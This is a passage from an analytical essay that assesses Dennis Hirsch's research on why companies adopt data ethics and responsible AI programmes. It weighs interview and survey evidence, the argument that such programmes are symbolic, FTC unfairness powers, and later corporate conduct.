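Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that data ethics managers have a stake in believing that their work makes their companies more competitive. The managers' jobs and budgets may depend on it. The problem is greater here because the sample favoured people committed to the work.

The interviews may exaggerate the business benefits of data ethics and understate the role of values. People usually like to give noble reasons for what they do, so it is somewhat reassuring that these managers talked so much about self-interest. But the managers had also learned that business arguments worked better on their colleagues than moral ones. Someone who spends every day presenting ethics as product improvement may describe it that way to a researcher too, even if their own reasons are moral.

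The evidence for the regulation and reticence motives is especially thin, because every quotation the book uses to support them comes from one consultant, Interviewee 7. The book nevertheless attributes the regulation motive to "the interviewees" in general. Hirsch told CyberWire that the team had heard all three of the regulatory aims, so other interviewees may well have mentioned them, but the book doesn't quote those people on the subject.

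Some of the consultant's remarks are also closer to advice than to reports of what companies had done, such as those about what "a business with smarts" would do or what "the smart ones" are going to do. The consultant had a professional interest in reticence risk, because the proposed remedy is a formal decision process and the consultant helped organisations set up tools for assessing risk. The consultant may still be right about the problem, and the health-care manager's account of faster reviews provides some independent support.

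The evidence for the employee motive has a similar weakness. The authors say that several interviewees linked data ethics to keeping staff, but they quote only the one from Silicon Valley. It is also not always clear who said what. The book attributes a remark about a "perfect storm" of company history and social responsibility to Interviewee 21 in one chapter and to Interviewee 2 in another.

The authors say that the interviews do not show which motives matter most. They do not report how many people gave each reason, using only phrases such as "several" and "a number of". *Corporate Data Ethics* (2020), an early paper by Hirsch and members of the team, presented the explanations for the field's growth as hypotheses. Hirsch has been more definite when writing or speaking alone. In his later essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, he wrote that some companies act on values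 that a founder or chief executive instilled, but that "most do it because they believe it enhances their competitiveness and bottom line". He also told CyberWire that reputation was a key motivator.

Five of the six motives are self-interested, but that does not mean that most companies act mainly out of self-interest. To support that claim, the team would have needed to establish each company's main motive, and the book does not report that they did. Hirsch may still be right, since he heard far more of the interviews than the book quotes.

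## How the reasons fare in surveys, fieldwork and company conduct

If companies adopt data ethics to protect their reputations, policies should be most common where outsiders are watching. The survey that followed the interviews allows a rough check of this, since it covered whether a company had a policy on the risks of big data and whether the media, advocacy groups, or employees and investors had pressed companies in its industry to do better.

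### Outside pressure

| Group | Had a policy | Comparison group | Had a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry had faced media pressure | 77% | Had not | 40% |
| Industry had faced pressure from advocacy groups | 75% | Had not | 50% |
| Industry had faced pressure from employees or investors | 80% | Had not | 58% |
| Company sold mainly to consumers | 86% | Sold mainly to businesses | 57% |

All four differences are in the direction one would expect if reputation matters, but none is statistically significant. Hirsch and colleagues had only 31 respondents in their core sample. For the last row they report a p-value of 0.21, which means that if the two kinds of company were equally likely to have a policy, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in five samples of this size.

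The pattern also has other possible explanations. A manager who runs a data ethics programme probably follows news about the industry's use of data, and so is more likely to report media pressure. Well-known consumer companies attract more journalists and may also have more money to spend on policies.

About half of respondents said media pressure on their industry began between 2015 and 2019, and almost three-quarters of those companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019. The authors conclude that pressure and policies grew at about the same time, but do not claim that one caused the other.

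The survey gives the least support to the idea that business partners drive data ethics, because companies that sold mainly to businesses were less likely to have a policy. Hirsch and his co-authors accept that reputation among partners may not be a common motive. These companies may instead deal with the issue in individual contracts.

The survey is little help on the employee motive, because it asked about employees and investors in a single question.

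### Expecting regulation

Almost 70 per cent of respondents expected new state regulation of analytics within five years, and almost half expected new federal regulation. The authors report a positive association between expecting state regulation and having a policy. The individual answers show how weak it is:

| "There will be new state regulation" | Share of respondents | Had a policy |
|---|---|---|
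| Strongly disagree | 5% | 0% |
| Somewhat disagree | 18% | 50% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 10% | 100% |
| Somewhat agree | 39% | 75% |
| Strongly agree | 28% | 60% |

The share with a policy was highest among respondents with no opinion, and lower among those who strongly expected regulation than among those who somewhat expected it, so it does not rise steadily with the expectation of regulation. The "strongly disagree" row represents one or two companies, and the neutral row two or three.

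When the rows are combined, about 69 per cent of the companies that expected state regulation had a policy, compared with 58 per cent of the rest. But the second group contains ten companies at most, so one more policy there would have closed most of the gap. These figures are compatible with the regulation motive, but they would look much the same without it.

### The 2023 survey

Hirsch returned to the subject in 2023 with Jared Ott and Angie Westover-Munoz, colleagues from his programme at Ohio State. This time they used the survey to ask directly what companies gained from responsible AI management. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, funded the research with an unrestricted gift.

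Hirsch and colleagues received 75 usable responses. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, one of the survey's distributors, had emailed it to 35,000 people. Many would not have qualified, but even if only one in ten did, the response rate would have been about 2 per cent. About 80 per cent of respondents worked for companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 45 per cent worked in information technology.

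The survey was also meant only for people who knew about their company's programme and felt able to put a value on it. This may have excluded many who had seen little sign of benefit. Hirsch told Ohio State's news service that a broader look at businesses would not give "such an optimistic picture" (Grabmeier, 2024, *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*).

Respondents rated six kinds of benefit:

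| Benefit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Product quality | 2.90 |
| Competitive advantage | 2.62 |
| Reputation for trustworthiness | 2.52 |
| Lower regulatory and legal risk | 2.42 |
| Corporate values | 2.09 |
| Employee relations | 1.64 |

The authors do not state the numerical scale, but the answers fit one from 0 (no value) to 4 (a great deal). On that scale, product quality falls just short of "a lot", and employee relations falls between "a little" and "a moderate amount". The percentages for a related question, on the programme's overall value, are consistent with 48 people answering, so probably about a third of the 75 respondents skipped these questions.

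### What the ratings change

The high rating for product quality surprised Hirsch. Interviewees had described better products as only one part of competitive advantage. Hirsch suggested to Grabmeier that employees with clear rules about AI "can innovate with a lot more confidence".

That is close to the interview finding about faster decisions, and Hirsch drew it from the earlier interviews. The survey did not test it, because its list of six benefits included product quality in place of faster decisions. A simpler explanation is that teams looking for possible harms test their products more thoroughly. Respondents did report more benefit from greater accuracy and from meeting customers' expectations than from fewer defects.

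The survey helps to separate regulatory aims that the interviews had left together. Respondents rated preparing for new rules and reducing liability higher than influencing rules or making them less likely, and the difference was statistically significant. By 2023, many companies may have decided that regulation was coming whatever they did.

The employee motive appears much weaker than the interviews suggested. One reason may be that few employees knew what their companies were doing, since only 37 per cent of companies gave staff targeted training in responsible AI. Companies that gave this training reported more benefit to employee relations, averaging 2.22 against 1.36 for the others. The benefit was mostly to morale and retention, not recruitment, although the Silicon Valley interviewee had also talked about recruitment.

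Business partners again mattered less than they had in the interviews. Respondents saw larger gains in reputation with regulators and customers than with partners or the media.

The authors also looked for links between particular activities and particular benefits, and describe eleven. These need caution because fourteen activities and six benefits make 84 possible pairs, of which about eight would pass the authors' 90 per cent confidence level by chance alone. The authors also required each link to be fairly large, which removes some chance results but not all. One of the eleven links is based on comparing companies that tracked new laws with those that didn't, but 94 per cent tracked them, so the comparison group was only a handful of companies.

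### Why perceived value is not a motive

The ratings show what managers thought their companies had gained from their programmes, which may differ from why the companies started them. A company might start a programme to avoid a scandal and only later find that it improves products. Another might start one mainly to prevent regulation and fail, so its manager would give that benefit a low rating.

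The problem is worst for corporate values, because a company that acts on principle will continue even if it gains little. Asking about gains is therefore a poor way to find such companies. Hirsch and colleagues take the low rating for corporate values as a sign that these programmes mainly serve business strategy, but employee relations, a self-interested reason, was rated lower still.

The ratings are managers' estimates rather than measured returns, as the authors acknowledge, and the survey did not compare them with the programmes' cost. Respondents also rated a general "competitive advantage" above higher revenue and lower costs, the benefits a company could check in its accounts.

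No respondent said their company got no value from responsible AI management, including the respondents (about seven, judging by the percentages) who described their company's programme as non-existent or not yet implemented. Some of these companies may have taken useful steps without calling them a programme. Still, the answers seem to partly reflect a general belief that responsible AI is good.

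Although 68 per cent of respondents called the work important or extremely important to their company, only 29 per cent said their company had put it into practice to a large or very large extent. Nearly two-thirds described their company's way of making ethical decisions about AI as ad hoc.

### The case that programmes are symbolic

Hirsch and colleagues suggest that companies may lack trained staff or need more time. Sceptics argue that a company that mainly wants a good reputation can get much of the benefit by having principles and a committee, whether or not they affect its products. Scholars call this symbolic compliance.

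The 2023 survey gives some support to this view. Between 53 and 60 per cent of companies had ethical principles, internal policies, an internal committee or a person in charge. Only 25 per cent measured how well they were doing on responsible AI, 19 per cent considered it when evaluating employees, and 13 per cent had an external advisory board. An engineer whose pay depends on finishing a product has little reason to delay it over an ethical concern that won't count in a performance review.

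Fieldwork with engineers strengthens the objection. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman studied technologists and the lawyers who worked with them. Earlier research had relied on chief privacy officers, who described ambitious programmes. Waldman found that the people designing products often understood privacy narrowly and that privacy barely affected their designs. Hirsch and colleagues cite this work in discussing the limits of their own interviews with senior managers.

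In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman went further and argued that companies' routines lead even committed privacy staff to do work that protects data collection. If he is right, a manager could describe a programme honestly and still be wrong about its effect.

In a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf studied the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies, whom they called "ethics owners". They described how ethics owners have to make ethics fit the company's existing methods and incentives, much as the ethics lead in Hirsch's study did by presenting ethical questions as product improvement. But this approach gives the ethics lead little to say when the harmful version of a product is also better for business.

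In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act carry out their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

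Their result poses a problem for data ethics, because no inspector enforces a company's promise to go beyond the law. Those facilities had promised to police their own compliance with existing law, so inspectors had a standard to check them against.

The sceptics' case is not conclusive. A new programme would also have a committee before it had good ways to measure performance, and Hirsch and colleagues note that reliable measures may not exist yet. Just over half the companies also said they used differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data or results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Using it changes the product as well as how the company is organised, although some respondents may have used the term loosely for any method of hiding identities.

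### Hirsch's reply

Hirsch does not claim that voluntary programmes are enough. The report on the 2023 survey warns against becoming "too enamored" of them and says government oversight is still needed. In the book, he and his co-authors call law "critical" but "rarely sufficient", because legislatures cannot foresee every use of a fast-changing technology. They think law works partly by pushing companies to govern themselves well.

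He also objects when companies leave too much to government. In *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?*, an article for Ohio State, Hirsch and Turner criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT partly to discover how people would misuse it, which they compared to using people as guinea pigs. They also thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shifted too much of developers' responsibility to the state when he asked senators for regulation in May 2023.

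Hirsch's own legal proposal relies on the FTC's existing power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair as well as deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Hirsch first applied this power to big data in *That's Unfair! Or is it?* (2015). In *From Individual Control to Social Protection* (2020), he argued that the FTC could use it to decide which uses of predictive analytics are acceptable, without waiting for new legislation.

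In the CompuCredit case, for example, customers could not avoid losing credit for visiting a marriage counsellor, because they did not know that such visits counted. The FTC would have had to decide whether the loss was a substantial injury and whether cheaper or more widely available credit outweighed it. The company faced the same moral judgement, but the FTC, as a public agency, would give its reasons and apply the result to other lenders.

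The proposal's test concerns injuries to consumers, so it doesn't easily cover workers who lose their jobs to automation. The FTC also has to find out about a hidden model before it can act, just as journalists and customers do.

Much also depends on whether the agency is willing to act. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that by April 2026 only two of its five commissioners were still serving, after President Trump had fired two Democrats and a Republican had left for another post. That month the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that Section 5 was "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to pass a national privacy law. Congress did not pass the Algorithmic Fairness Act of 2020, a Senate bill that Hirsch's 2020 article helped inspire, according to Moritz College of Law's *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D*.

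### What companies have done since

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They referred to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

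Hirsch used Google as his example of employees' influence, but the written limit Google adopted under pressure from staff lasted less than seven years. Employees may have had influence at the time, but the limit's short life suggests that such commitments can disappear when competition grows and the pressure from staff fades.

That September, by contrast, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud storage and AI services. The *Guardian* and its reporting partners had revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft said its review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

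This case supports the reputation motive, and perhaps the employee motive, though the two kinds of pressure came at the same time. It is also some evidence that written policies have value, because Microsoft's terms already prohibited such surveillance and critics could use them against the company. But Microsoft enforced the terms only after journalists had exposed a customer's conduct, so the case provides little evidence about harms that stay secret.

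Regulation is harder to connect with a particular voluntary limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said on television in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI, and called for more regulation. He may well mean it, but a company that spends heavily on safety also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs, so his statement fits both values and self-interest.

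According to Shumaker, Loop & Kendrick's *From Disclosure to Defense*, 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies now disclose AI risks in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, up from 12 per cent in 2023. But securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and a company can disclose a risk without reducing it.

AI developers also differ from most of the companies Hirsch studied. A retailer or insurer that uses analytics usually knows whom its predictions affect, and many of them are its customers. A developer sells a general-purpose system and may never see how others use it, and a serious failure could harm people who have no dealings with the developer. Developers also compete over how capable their systems are, so a limit on capability can hurt them more than a limit on marketing hurts a retailer. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie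 Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that developers' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Hirsch has turned to helping companies build responsible AI programmes. He wrote a *Guide to Responsible AI Management* for managers who are starting one, and presented it in a webinar announced in FPF's *Responsible AI Management & CRAIG Webinar* (2025). He also directs the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), a research centre run by four universities. According to Ohio State University, the National Science Foundation pays the centre's administrative costs, and member companies and government agencies fund the research. Meta and Cisco, which gave money for Hirsch's earlier studies, are involved.

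Companies' willingness to pay for such research is a modest sign that they take the subject seriously. Yet Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern University's Responsible AI Practice, said responsible AI is typically the first part of an AI project that a company cuts. Northeastern Global News' *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center* reports her view that the centre's structure protects the researchers' objectivity. But the member companies identify the problems, and they may be less likely to suggest studying harms they profit from.
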